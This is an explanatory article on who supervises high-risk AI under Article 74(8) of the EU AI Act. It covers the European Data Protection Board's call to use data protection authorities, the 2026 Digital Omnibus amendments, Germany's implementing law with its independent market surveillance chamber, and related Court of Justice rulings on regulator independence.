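# The European Data Protection Board's 2024 call for data protection authorities to supervise high-risk AI under Article 74(8) of the AI Act

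## What Article 74(8) requires and how it was written

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It leaves most of its enforcement to the member states, each of which has to name the public bodies responsible. Article 74(8) limits which bodies they can choose for some of the most sensitive uses of AI, including face recognition by the police, lie detection at the border and software meant to sway voters. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (the board), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked governments to choose those authorities. Article 74(8) lists them first but does not require governments to choose them, since it also allows another authority that meets the same conditions.

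### Two laws for one system

The AI Act uses the mechanisms of EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machines. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The Act bans a few practices and allows "high-risk" systems only under strict requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, among other things. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because its intended use is listed in Annex III.

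A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections. Article 70 requires every member state to have at least one, which must work "independently, impartially and without bias". Such authorities already existed for ordinary goods under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and Article 74(1) extends that regulation to AI by treating every AI system as a product. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, a chapter of a legal commentary, observe that this wording settles whether an AI system is a product. They also report a concern that authorities used to product safety may take too simple a view of how AI works. Perhaps for that reason, the Act assigns some AI systems to other authorities. Regulators of particular products normally supervise the AI in those products, and financial supervisors normally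 supervise AI in financial services. Article 74(8) makes a further exception for policing, borders, justice and elections.

Data protection law predates the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, while the Law Enforcement Directive governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its founding treaties require an independent authority to oversee compliance with such rules, so every member state has a data protection authority. These authorities can act against unlawful uses of personal data whether or not AI is involved.

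Under Article 2(7), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, apart from two narrow provisions on reusing data. Nearly all police AI systems handle personal data and therefore fall under both the AI Act and the Directive. The data protection authority supervises these systems under the Directive regardless, so a government decides under Article 74(8) only who supervises them under the AI Act.

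### The systems it covers

The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. Article 74(8) begins with a list of systems and treats biometrics differently from the rest.

Point 1 of Annex III lists three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, those that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and those that infer emotions. Article 74(8) covers these systems only "in so far as" they are used for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy. The same biometric product can therefore fall under one supervisor when the police use it and another when a shopkeeper does.

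Points 6, 7 and 8 come in whole, with no such filter:

- Point 6 covers law enforcement: tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime or of offending, polygraphs, tools that judge the reliability of evidence, and the profiling of people during investigations. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of software that assesses the risk of domestic violence from police reports, victims' statements and social services records.
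- Point 7 covers migration, asylum and borders: polygraphs again, risk assessments of people who enter or want to enter a country, help with deciding asylum, visa and residence applications, and the identification of people, though not the checking of travel documents.
- Point 8 covers software that helps judges to research and apply the law, and systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote. It leaves out tools that merely organise a campaign and whose output voters never see.

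The systems in points 6 and 7 are used by the state or by someone acting for it, but election systems may well be used by a political party or private consultancy trying to influence votes. A government that follows the board's advice makes its data protection authority responsible for supervising campaign technology as well as the police.

### The supervisor it allows

For all these systems, member states must designate either the data protection authorities competent under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, or "any other authority" designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of that Directive. How much freedom those three words give member states is disputed.

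Articles 41 to 44 of the Directive set out the conditions. Article 41 requires each state to have at least one independent public authority to monitor the Directive's application, and lets the state use its GDPR authority for this. Article 42 requires the authority to be completely independent. Its members may not take instructions from anyone or hold an incompatible job. The state must give the authority the people, equipment, premises and money it needs, and a separate public budget. The authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members. Under Article 43, parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent appointing body appoints the members by a transparent procedure. Members need suitable qualifications and experience, particularly in data protection, and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for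 the post. Article 44 leaves the details to national law but sets a minimum term of four years and binds members and staff to professional secrecy.

This is much more than Article 70 of the AI Act requires of an ordinary market surveillance authority, which must act independently but whose head has no guaranteed term of office. However, Article 74(8) does not refer to the later articles of the Directive, which set out a data protection authority's tasks and powers. Any other authority designated under Article 74(8) must therefore be as independent as a data protection authority, but it does not gain that authority's powers under the Directive.

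Recital 159 of the AI Act fills part of the gap. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves. This one says the authority should have effective powers to investigate and correct, including access to at least all personal data being processed and all information it needs for its tasks, and should use those powers with complete independence. Its text covers only biometric systems, but it would be strange if a supervisor of police profiling software were meant to have less power or independence. The recital also says that the AI Act's limits on access to sensitive operational data do not affect a supervisor's powers under the Law Enforcement Directive. Such data concerns criminal investigations, and disclosing it could endanger the proceedings. Where the AI Act limits access, a data protection authority can still rely on its powers under the Directive, but another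 authority may have none.

The last sentence of Article 74(8) bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of judges or interfering with them when they act in their judicial capacity. Presumably a supervisor may still examine whether a legal research tool sold to courts meets the Act's requirements, but not how a judge relied on it in deciding a case. Article 74(9), which makes the European Data Protection Supervisor the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, has a similar exception for the EU's Court of Justice.

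### A worked example

Suppose a police force compares a face from a security camera with a database of images to find out who committed a burglary. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists almost exactly this case as remote biometric identification under point 1 of Annex III. Because the purpose is law enforcement, Article 74(8) applies, and the body the state has designated for such systems supervises this one under the AI Act. The data protection authority supervises the same operation under the Law Enforcement Directive. If the state has also given that authority the AI Act role, one body applies both laws to the system; otherwise two bodies do. When an officer at the roadside checks a driver's fingerprint against the one stored on the driver's identity card, the Commission classes this as verification of identity, which point 1 excludes.

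A shop's system that infers from customers' faces whether they are pleased or annoyed performs emotion recognition, so it is also high-risk under point 1. The Commission treats software that detects anger in the voices of call-centre customers the same way. But the shop's purpose is commercial, so Article 74(8) does not apply. The state's ordinary market surveillance authority supervises the system under the AI Act, and the data protection authority supervises the shop's handling of its customers' data under the GDPR. If a police force puts similar software into body-worn cameras to flag people who look aggressive, another of the Commission's examples, Article 74(8) governs the choice of supervisor.

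When an employer uses AI to filter job applications, the system is high-risk under point 4 of Annex III, which Article 74(8) does not mention. The ordinary market surveillance authority applies the AI Act, and the data protection authority applies the GDPR to the applicants' data. Article 74(8) leaves governments free to have their data protection authorities supervise these systems under the AI Act as well, but does not require it.

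### The powers that come with the role

Whichever body becomes the market surveillance authority can examine a system more closely than most regulators can. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 already allows it to carry out unannounced inspections and to acquire products under a cover identity and take them apart. Article 74(5) allows the authority to do both remotely, although Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou find it hard to tell what that means. The authority can order corrective measures and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page.

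The AI Act adds two powers of its own. Under Article 74(12), providers must give the authority full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data with which they trained, validated and tested it, so far as this is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks. Under Article 74(13), the authority can obtain the source code on a reasoned request if two conditions hold together:

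1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests and audits that the provider's data and documentation make possible, or these have proved insufficient.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou justifiably criticise the Act for giving no example of when access is relevant or necessary. They also report a warning made during the negotiations that the data sets may no longer exist when an inspector asks for them, and that a duty to keep them could conflict with the principle that nobody should hold more personal data than necessary. A data protection authority that both supervised high-risk AI and enforced data protection law would have to resolve that conflict internally.

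A data protection authority that is not a market surveillance authority has much weaker powers under the AI Act. Article 77 gives powers to national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. These bodies may request any information or documentation that exists under the AI Act if they need it for their own mandate. They must now send the request to the market surveillance authority, which has to grant access and, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the requesting body can make a reasoned request for a technical test, which the market surveillance authority organises with that body closely involved.

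Article 77 gives no express right to source code and no power to order a correction. A data protection authority relying on Article 77 can still use its powers under data protection law, for instance to stop a police force from processing data unlawfully. But the authority cannot decide whether an AI system is accurate enough, or has enough human oversight, to satisfy the AI Act.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

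The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act let member states choose who would supervise police and border systems. Under Article 63(5) of the draft, they could name either data protection authorities or the bodies that already oversaw the police, immigration or asylum authorities using the systems. The draft did not yet require those bodies to be as independent as a data protection authority.

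The board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected two months later in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They pointed out that the draft did not require supervisory authorities to be independent. It also made market surveillance authorities report to the Commission, which seemed to them incompatible with the independence of data protection authorities. Their main legal objection was that Article 63(5) mentioned data protection authorities only as market surveillance bodies, and only as one option among others. In their view, this fell short of the independent control that the Charter and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU require.

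The opinion applied this objection, which was based on Article 16, to the parts of the draft that rested on that article, notably the limits on live face recognition by the police in public places. Most of the draft rested on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The board and the Supervisor still wanted data protection authorities to become the national supervisors for the whole Act, for practical reasons such as their existing expertise and the benefit to companies of a single point of contact.

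Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou record that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each removed the option of choosing the existing overseers of police and border forces. The final text adopted the standard of independence that the board and the Supervisor wanted, but did not reserve the role for data protection authorities. It also kept the duty to report. Article 74(2) requires market surveillance authorities to inform the Commission every year about prohibited uses of AI and the measures they took. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that the new text fully answers the complaint, because data protection authorities still act under it "only" as market surveillance authorities, perhaps without the independence that the Charter requires for data protection. This concern is weaker for their data protection work, which continues under its own laws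 and safeguards.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, when, according to the European Commission (2025), the Act's governance rules began to apply. Article 74 itself has applied since 2 August 2026. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with a new date of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. One official reason for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

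If a police force's system is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the police have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A supervisor designated today can enforce the Act's prohibitions, but the high-risk obligations do not apply for another year.

The Digital Omnibus left Article 74 unchanged, including paragraphs 8 and 9, but rewrote Article 77. Previously, a fundamental rights authority could directly request documentation on the high-risk systems in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now its requests under the Act go through that authority. Its right of access also covers more material and is no longer limited to Annex III, and the two authorities must help each other. Bodies that can demand information directly from companies or police forces under other laws keep that power. But the choice of market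 surveillance authority now matters more, because other bodies' access under the AI Act depends on that authority.

A change to Article 75 also affects some systems covered by Article 74(8). It gives the AI Office, the European Commission's department for implementing the Act, exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For systems built on a company's own model, there are exceptions for those that police and border authorities provide themselves and for the administration of justice, but none for elections. The AI Office therefore supervises a vote-influencing system built on its provider's own model, whatever national authority a government has designated. The same seems to apply to a commercial vendor that sells the police a tool built on its own model. The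 police force that uses the tool stays under national supervision.

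## Why the board wants data protection authorities to do the job

On 16 July 2024, the board adopted Statement 3/2024 on the role of data protection authorities under the AI Act. This was four days after the EU published the Act and more than a year before member states had to designate their authorities. The statement is not binding, because member states alone decide which authorities to designate. The board's press release of 17 July lists four recommendations. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, summarised the same four on 18 July in *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems* (2024).

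### The four recommendations

The board recommends that governments make data protection authorities the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. It argues that they already have experience and expertise in how AI affects fundamental rights, particularly the protection of personal data. The Act already permits this choice and lists it first, and the board adds a preference for it over the alternative.

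The Act contains no such preference for other high-risk AI, and the board is more cautious here. It says governments should "consider" data protection authorities for these systems too, taking account of the national authority's views, particularly in sectors where AI is likely to affect people's rights over their data. Software that filters job applications would be an obvious candidate. The board's position is a considerable retreat from 2021, when it and the Supervisor wanted data protection authorities to supervise the whole Act. Consulting the national authority presumably gives it a chance to decline work it has no staff for. The CNIL's version reads more like a demand because it leaves out both the consultation and the word "consider".

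The Act also requires each state to name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The board wants any data protection authority that is a market surveillance authority to take this role, for the public and for counterparts in other countries and at EU level. The press release gives only general reasons, such as better coordination and legal certainty. The arrangement would help someone who suspects that an algorithm has treated them unfairly but does not know which law applies. It is harder to defend where the authority supervises only the systems in Article 74(8), because it would then receive enquiries about AI in lifts and medical devices and have to forward nearly all of them.

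The board's remaining recommendation, on cooperation, matters most where a government ignores the others. The board wants clear procedures for cooperation between market surveillance authorities and the other regulators that supervise AI systems, including data protection authorities. It also wants "appropriate cooperation" between the AI Office and both the data protection authorities and the board itself. Article 74(10) already requires member states to facilitate coordination between their authorities, but it does not specify how.

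### "As already indicated in the AI Act"

These words introduce the first recommendation in the press release. The CNIL's English text has "suggested" instead of "indicated", which is better. "Indicated" is true if it means only that the Act mentions data protection authorities, but a minister who read nothing else would probably conclude that the Act had already chosen them. Article 74(8) also allows another authority that meets the same conditions, which the press release omits. When the legislators wanted one particular supervisor, they offered no alternative, as in Article 74(9), which names the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's institutions.

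One point in the board's favour is that a government that wants another authority must find or create one just as independent as the data protection authority it already has, which may not be worth the trouble. But that is an argument about good policy, and the Act does not settle it. The CNIL, by contrast, overstates member states' freedom when it writes that the Act leaves the nature of the authorities to them. This is roughly true of most AI systems, but for the systems it covers, Article 74(8) rules out, for example, a department of the interior ministry.

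### The argument for one supervisor

In the press release on the statement, Deputy Chair Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou said data protection authorities should have a prominent role in enforcing the Act because most AI systems process personal data. She said their "full independence and deep understanding of the risks of AI for fundamental rights" made them suited to the role.

If a police force uses face recognition, the data protection authority must already supervise it under the Law Enforcement Directive. To do so, the authority has to learn where the images came from, how often the system picks out the wrong person and whether an officer checks the result before acting on it. A market surveillance authority needs most of the same facts to apply the AI Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. If the two authorities are separate, the state pays for two investigations,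 the police answer to two bodies, and those bodies may judge the same facts differently. A single authority could gather the facts once and keep its decisions under both laws consistent.

A system can satisfy the AI Act and still be unlawful under data protection law, so two authorities can reach different decisions about it without conflicting. They conflict when one requires what the other forbids, which could happen with tests for bias. Suppose a market surveillance authority tells a vendor to find out whether its face recognition makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The vendor then needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its test images, and EU law severely restricts the use of such data. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) the board and the Supervisor maintain that data protection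 authorities are "first and foremost" competent to supervise this use. The market surveillance authority could therefore demand the test while a data protection authority prohibited the use of the data it requires.

Independence is a weaker reason to choose data protection authorities than Loizidou Nicolaidou suggests, because any authority designated under Article 74(8) must be equally independent. Their only advantage here is that they are already independent, while a new body would still have to establish its independence. Her point about personal data is rather broad, since by itself it would justify having data protection authorities supervise almost everything the Act covers.

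The candidates differ in how well they know the risks to rights. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's report on five years of supervising AI, covers transparency, the legal basis for using data, the right to object, children and automated decisions. These are data protection questions, but the AI Act adds others that are closer to engineering.

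The risk of conflicting decisions is probably the best reason for a single supervisor, but it applies only within one country. Data protection authorities in different countries also disagree with each other. PPC Land's *EDPB presses EU for data sharing law as AI complaints strain regulators* (2026) cites the Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR, which found that authorities in three member states each took a different view of the legal basis for using personal data in a clinical trial. Some authorities had also published national guidelines that contradicted the board's.

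### The duty to cooperate

EU law already has a rule for regulators whose work overlaps, and it comes from a dispute about Facebook. The company collected data about what its users did on and off the network and linked it to their accounts. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that Facebook had abused its dominant position. It based this finding on a breach of data protection rules, which no competition authority had done before. The case reached a court in Düsseldorf, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority may decide that a company has breached those rules.

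In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21), the Court of Justice held in July 2023 that a competition authority may decide whether a company has breached the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. But the EU treaties oblige national authorities to cooperate sincerely, and the Court derived a procedure from this duty. The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, although it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is unsure what the ruling covers, or a data protection authority is still investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait. It must also consult if it suspects a breach that nobody has investigated. If the data protection authority does not respond within a reasonable time, as it is required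 to, the competition authority can carry on alone.

The duty of sincere cooperation extends beyond competition law. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, argues that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission. The board and the Supervisor cite the judgment when they discuss cooperation under the AI Act. If the same procedure applies under the Act, a market surveillance authority that encountered a data protection question would have to follow the data protection authority's ruling on it.

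The judgment only partly helps the board. It protects data protection authorities' last word on their own law, subject to the courts, but it also means that a government can give the AI Act role to another body with less risk of contradictory decisions. How far that risk falls depends on whether cooperation works. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) doubted that the duty to cooperate would be very effective in practice, and the board's own experience since then lends some support to that doubt.

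### What the chair has argued

On 29 August 2024 the Commission, at the request of its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote to the board about the statement. The board's chair, Anu Talus, replied on 6 November to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, and raised Article 74(8) in *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement* (2024).

Most of Talus's letter concerns working relations. She invited Sioli to the board's December plenary and the AI Office to a technical meeting on a forthcoming opinion about AI models. She also offered to present that opinion to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a separate body in which the member states coordinate their application of the Act. Only one sentence is about who should supervise high-risk AI. In it, she asks for "due account" to be taken of the requirements in Article 74(8). Read literally, this is a small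 request, because a government that designates another sufficiently independent authority has taken full account of them. The AI Office also does not appoint national supervisors, so the most it could do was remind governments of the provision.

By January 2026 the deadline for designations had passed. When the board published its view of the proposed Digital Omnibus (*114th Plenary meeting*, 2026), Talus said that data protection authorities must keep a central role. Almost any choice of supervisor is compatible with that role, given the powers these authorities have under their own laws.

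Talus made her most concrete argument, about sharing information, in July 2026. After a meeting in Dublin, the board (2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information. Talus said that "first-hand experience" of working with other digital regulators had shown the need for stronger legislation. She also told the news service MLex about "practical challenges" (Figueiredo, 2026, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*). PPC Land explains that regulators generally cannot pass confidential findings to each other without explicit permission in law. On 2 December 2026 the board published the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*. Regulators can use it to agree on how they will work together, but an agreement cannot release them from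 a legal duty of secrecy.

An authority that does both jobs has much less need of permission to use information it already holds. Talus did not present this as a reason to combine the two roles under Article 74(8), but it is a better reason than some of those in the 2024 press release. The amended Article 77 reduces the problem for documents that exist under the AI Act, though not for everything an investigation turns up. In its July announcement, the board also admitted that complaints, partly about AI, were already straining the authorities' resources, which was awkward for bodies that had asked for more work.

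### The joint opinion and the joint guidelines

The board and the Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus on 20 January 2026. The opinion does not repeat the call to designate data protection authorities. It refers to these authorities "regardless of whether" they also have tasks under the AI Act, and it cites Statement 3/2024 only in support of clearer cooperation.

Several of the board's requests would protect data protection authorities where another body became the market surveillance authority. The board and the Supervisor welcomed the plan to send fundamental rights authorities' requests through the market surveillance authority, but feared it would be inefficient. They wanted the market surveillance authority to act purely as an administrative channel, passing on information without undue delay and without judging whether a request was necessary or proportionate.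 They also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities could still demand information directly under data protection law, and it now does.

The board and the Supervisor accepted that central supervision by the AI Office has advantages for systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. But they worried that, because the Office's powers are exclusive, national authorities might be unable to act if it chose not to. They asked for close coordination with data protection authorities wherever such systems put privacy at risk, and for an explicit rule keeping the EU institutions' own systems under the Supervisor. The board also sought a permanent observer's seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the Supervisor already has one.

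The opinion also mentions guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which the board is writing jointly with the Commission. Talus had told Sioli in November 2024 that the board had started on them. A year later, Andrews (2025) reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected them by early 2026. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that an EU official had promised a draft for consultation "in the coming months". By the summer, Roccia (2026) thought a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, in *A sneak peek into upcoming guidelines on GDPR, AI Act interplay*. The Commission and the board do not appear to have published even the draft by early December.

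According to Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the board, the planned guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with worked examples. They cannot choose a national supervisor, but they could simplify compliance for organisations that have two. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The guidelines may allow an organisation to cover both assessments in one document, which two authorities would then read.

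## Why a government may choose another authority

A government that rejects the board's advice can point out that Article 74(8) offers a second option, which the EU's legislators presumably expected some member states to use. It can add that the AI Act is mainly product law. Whoever supervises police face recognition has to judge technical documentation, test results and risk management. A company that sells similar software to police forces and shops would also rather deal with one regulator than two. Germany acted on this view in July 2026, in a law whose central choice its data protection authorities had opposed for months.

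### Germany's reasons

The German federal government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), to parliament in March 2026, seven months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. In the reasons attached to the bill, the government considered giving supervision of the Article 74(8) systems to an existing independent body, such as the federal data protection commissioner, but decided against it. It argued that dividing the work would blur responsibilities and leave companies and public offices with several contacts. It also argued that the authorities might interpret the Act differently, because data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, and that they would all compete for scarce AI specialists.

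The Act supports the point about experience. An outside body, known as a notified body, must assess some biometric systems before anyone may use them. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, Article 43 gives the assessment to the market surveillance authority designated under Article 74(8). That authority therefore has to certify products as well as investigate them, which is quite different from what data protection authorities usually do.

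The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) replied in a statement for a parliamentary hearing on 23 March, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). She called the remark about experience a problematic generalisation. She pointed out that the Act uses the independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for the most sensitive systems, and that protecting fundamental rights is part of regulating AI well, not opposed to it. Both points are fair, but neither shows that her office has ever regulated a product. The closest example she gave was "ReguLab", her office's scheme for trying out new technology under supervision, which also concerns data protection.

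The argument for a single regulator is harder to accept because the German law does not create one. Existing product regulators supervise AI in the products they regulate, the financial supervisor covers most AI in finance, and the media regulators cover AI in journalism. The Länder, Germany's sixteen federal states, supervise their own public bodies. The bill justifies the arrangement for products on the ground that it uses existing structures and spares companies duplicate ones. The data protection authorities make the same argument about AI in policing. According to the bill, a single authority for all AI would have taken too long to set up. In June 2026 the responsible parliamentary committee still described a "one-stop shop" as a goal to pursue, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Bundesrat,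 the chamber that represents the Länder, also wanted more central supervision of AI in regulated products, partly to save the Länder money, according to its *Drucksache 97/26 (Beschluss)* (2026).

The worry about conflicting interpretations is stronger in Germany than elsewhere because the country has eighteen data protection authorities, one federal and seventeen in the Länder, including two in Bavaria. A software company now generally answers to the authority of its own Land. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted a two-page plan to move the supervision of businesses to the federal commissioner as far as possible, while the Länder keep the supervision of their own public bodies, according to KIberblick's *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (2026). If parliament agrees, companies that sell AI to the police will mostly deal with one data protection authority, and the government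 will have much less reason not to choose the federal commissioner.

### What "any other authority" means

Article 74(8) offers an alternative to data protection authorities, which contradicts the claim by some of the German authorities that their government had no choice. In a September 2025 press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that EU law had already given the task to data protection authorities and that the German legislature was not free to decide otherwise.

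A month later the DSK, the conference of all the German authorities, made a more careful argument in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It accepted that there is a second option, but only for countries where a separate, completely independent authority already supervises police data under the Law Enforcement Directive. Such a country could give that authority the AI Act role and use its experience. The DSK relied on recital 159, which mentions powers that the Directive has conferred on market surveillance authorities. Only an authority that already supervises police data could have received such powers.

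However, the first option already covers these authorities. It includes data protection authorities competent under either the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, so a country with a separate supervisor for police data can designate that supervisor under the first option. On the DSK's reading, the words "any other authority" would add nothing, and courts are generally reluctant to treat part of a law as superfluous.

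The recital also supports the DSK's position less than it appears to. Its reference to powers under the Directive can be read as simply protecting those powers where a market surveillance authority has them. Its last sentence deals with disclosure to "national data protection authorities" as if they might be different bodies from the market surveillance authorities. The DSK also argues that legislators were able to agree in the negotiations to let the police use live face recognition only because the Act guaranteed suitable supervision. That may well be so, but a body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 could be suitable too.

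By March 2026 the federal commissioner was no longer asking for the supervisory role. In her statement to parliament, she asked for clearer rules on cooperation instead.

### How the German law works

Germany's final law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is dated 22 July and has been in force since 29 July. It makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways, the market surveillance authority for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority.

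For the systems in Article 74(8), the law sets up an "AI market surveillance chamber" inside the agency. The agency's president chairs it, the two vice-presidents are its other members, and they decide by majority. It is modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory cases. The new chamber handles a case from beginning to end, so it can open an investigation itself. It uses the agency's staff and equipment, and employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it. The law declares the chamber completely independent and forbids it to seek or accept instructions. It must report to the Bundestag every year, starting in March 2027.

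If the federal police buy face recognition software, the chamber can check whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements, but the law places several limits on what the chamber can do about the police.

- It does not review the authorisation of an individual use. The Act requires a court or another authority to approve certain searches with biometric identification, and the government wanted to avoid a second, conflicting decision about the same search. The chamber checks that the police have kept the required record, but not whether the operation was lawful.
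- It cannot normally collect data from a public body where this would expose a confidential source or classified information. It may still do so in a particular case if it needs the data for its work and takes the necessary precautions.
- If it finds a breach, it must inform the ministry or other body that oversees the police force and let that body comment before it acts. With most public bodies it can skip this step in an emergency. With law enforcement authorities it cannot.
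- It cannot fine the police, because the law exempts public bodies from fines.

The second limit is hard to reconcile with recital 159, which calls for access to all the personal data a system processes, although the exception for particular cases probably gives the chamber enough flexibility. The rule on comments seems harder to defend, because the chamber must wait for a reply or until a reasonable deadline passes, even if a system is producing false matches and innocent people are being stopped.

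### Who supervises the police in the Länder

Most German police officers and judges work for a Land, and the chamber has no authority over AI that Land police forces and courts develop or use. Each Land must name a supervisor in its own law, and the bill's explanatory memorandum confirms that this supervisor must meet the conditions in Article 74(8) where the article applies. The federal law therefore does not decide whether data protection authorities will supervise the AI used in most German policing.

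Every German Land already has a data protection authority that meets the conditions, and copying the federal solution would mean creating a small independent chamber in each Land. It is not yet clear how many Länder will designate their data protection authority. The federal police answer to separate bodies under the AI Act and data protection law, but in a Land that designates its data protection authority, one body will apply both laws to the Land's police.

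The position of private suppliers is less clear. The government exempted the Länder because a federal authority may not supervise them, but that reason does not apply to a company that sells its product to the federal police and the police of several Länder. If every supervisor examined the product separately, the company would face the differing interpretations that the government wanted to prevent. The agency is supposed to coordinate the supervisors through a new centre and can set up a joint committee with the Länder, but it cannot give them instructions.

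### Which objections the law met

The exemption for the Länder is the data protection authorities' one clear success. The draft of September 2025 had put the agency in charge of AI used by Länder authorities. The DSK objected that the federal power to regulate the economy, on which the government was relying, does not cover a police force or school authority that uses AI for its own purposes and takes no part in a market. Hamburg raised a similar objection in its comments on the draft, citing education, policing and justice. The government changed this part before the bill reached parliament.

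The DSK objected, unsuccessfully, that a second authority would only add paperwork because data protection authorities would go on supervising the same police systems under the Law Enforcement Directive. The overlap does exist at federal level, and the government responded with rules on cooperation. Market surveillance authorities must involve data protection authorities where their responsibilities are affected, and each must tell the other about measures it intends to take. They may also exchange information, including personal data and business secrets, where strictly necessary. In July 2026, the board asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for sharing information, and these rules supply much of it for AI supervision in Germany.

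The rules do not settle who decides when the authorities disagree. The DSK wanted the law to state that data protection authorities make the final decision on data protection questions. The federal commissioner proposed a more detailed procedure, in which she and her colleagues would issue binding guidelines for simple cases and the market surveillance authority would have to obtain the data protection authority's assessment in complicated ones. She also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities interpret the Act's exception for using sensitive data to detect bias. Parliament adopted none of this, which leaves the authorities with the procedure from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* and a general duty to "involve" each other.

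Parliament added a requirement for the government to evaluate the new structure within eighteen months, by the end of January 2028. The obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III start only in December 2027, so there will be almost nothing to evaluate by then. A second evaluation, due by July 2029, should be more informative. For that one, the government must consider whether enforcement is effective, light on bureaucracy and friendly to innovation, and take account of the views of companies, authorities and civil society. The law does not specifically require the government to assess whether the chamber has been independent.

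### Is the chamber independent enough?

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against several member states over the independence of their data protection authorities, and its judgments on Germany and Austria are relevant to the chamber. Both concern the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR, but the Law Enforcement Directive now uses the same standard of complete independence.

In *Commission v Germany* (Case C-518/07), the Court ruled in 2010 against the German states' oversight of the authorities that supervised companies' use of data. It held that such an authority must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, and that the mere risk of a government politically influencing its decisions is enough to compromise its independence. The Court rejected Germany's argument that the authorities only had to be independent from the companies, and that the oversight only ensured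 that the authorities obeyed the law.

*Commission v Austria* (Case C-614/10), from 2012, is closer to the present case, because the members of the Austrian data protection commission were already free from instructions. The Court held that this was not enough. The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official whose superior could assess his work. The commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, whose officials staffed it, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about the commission's work.

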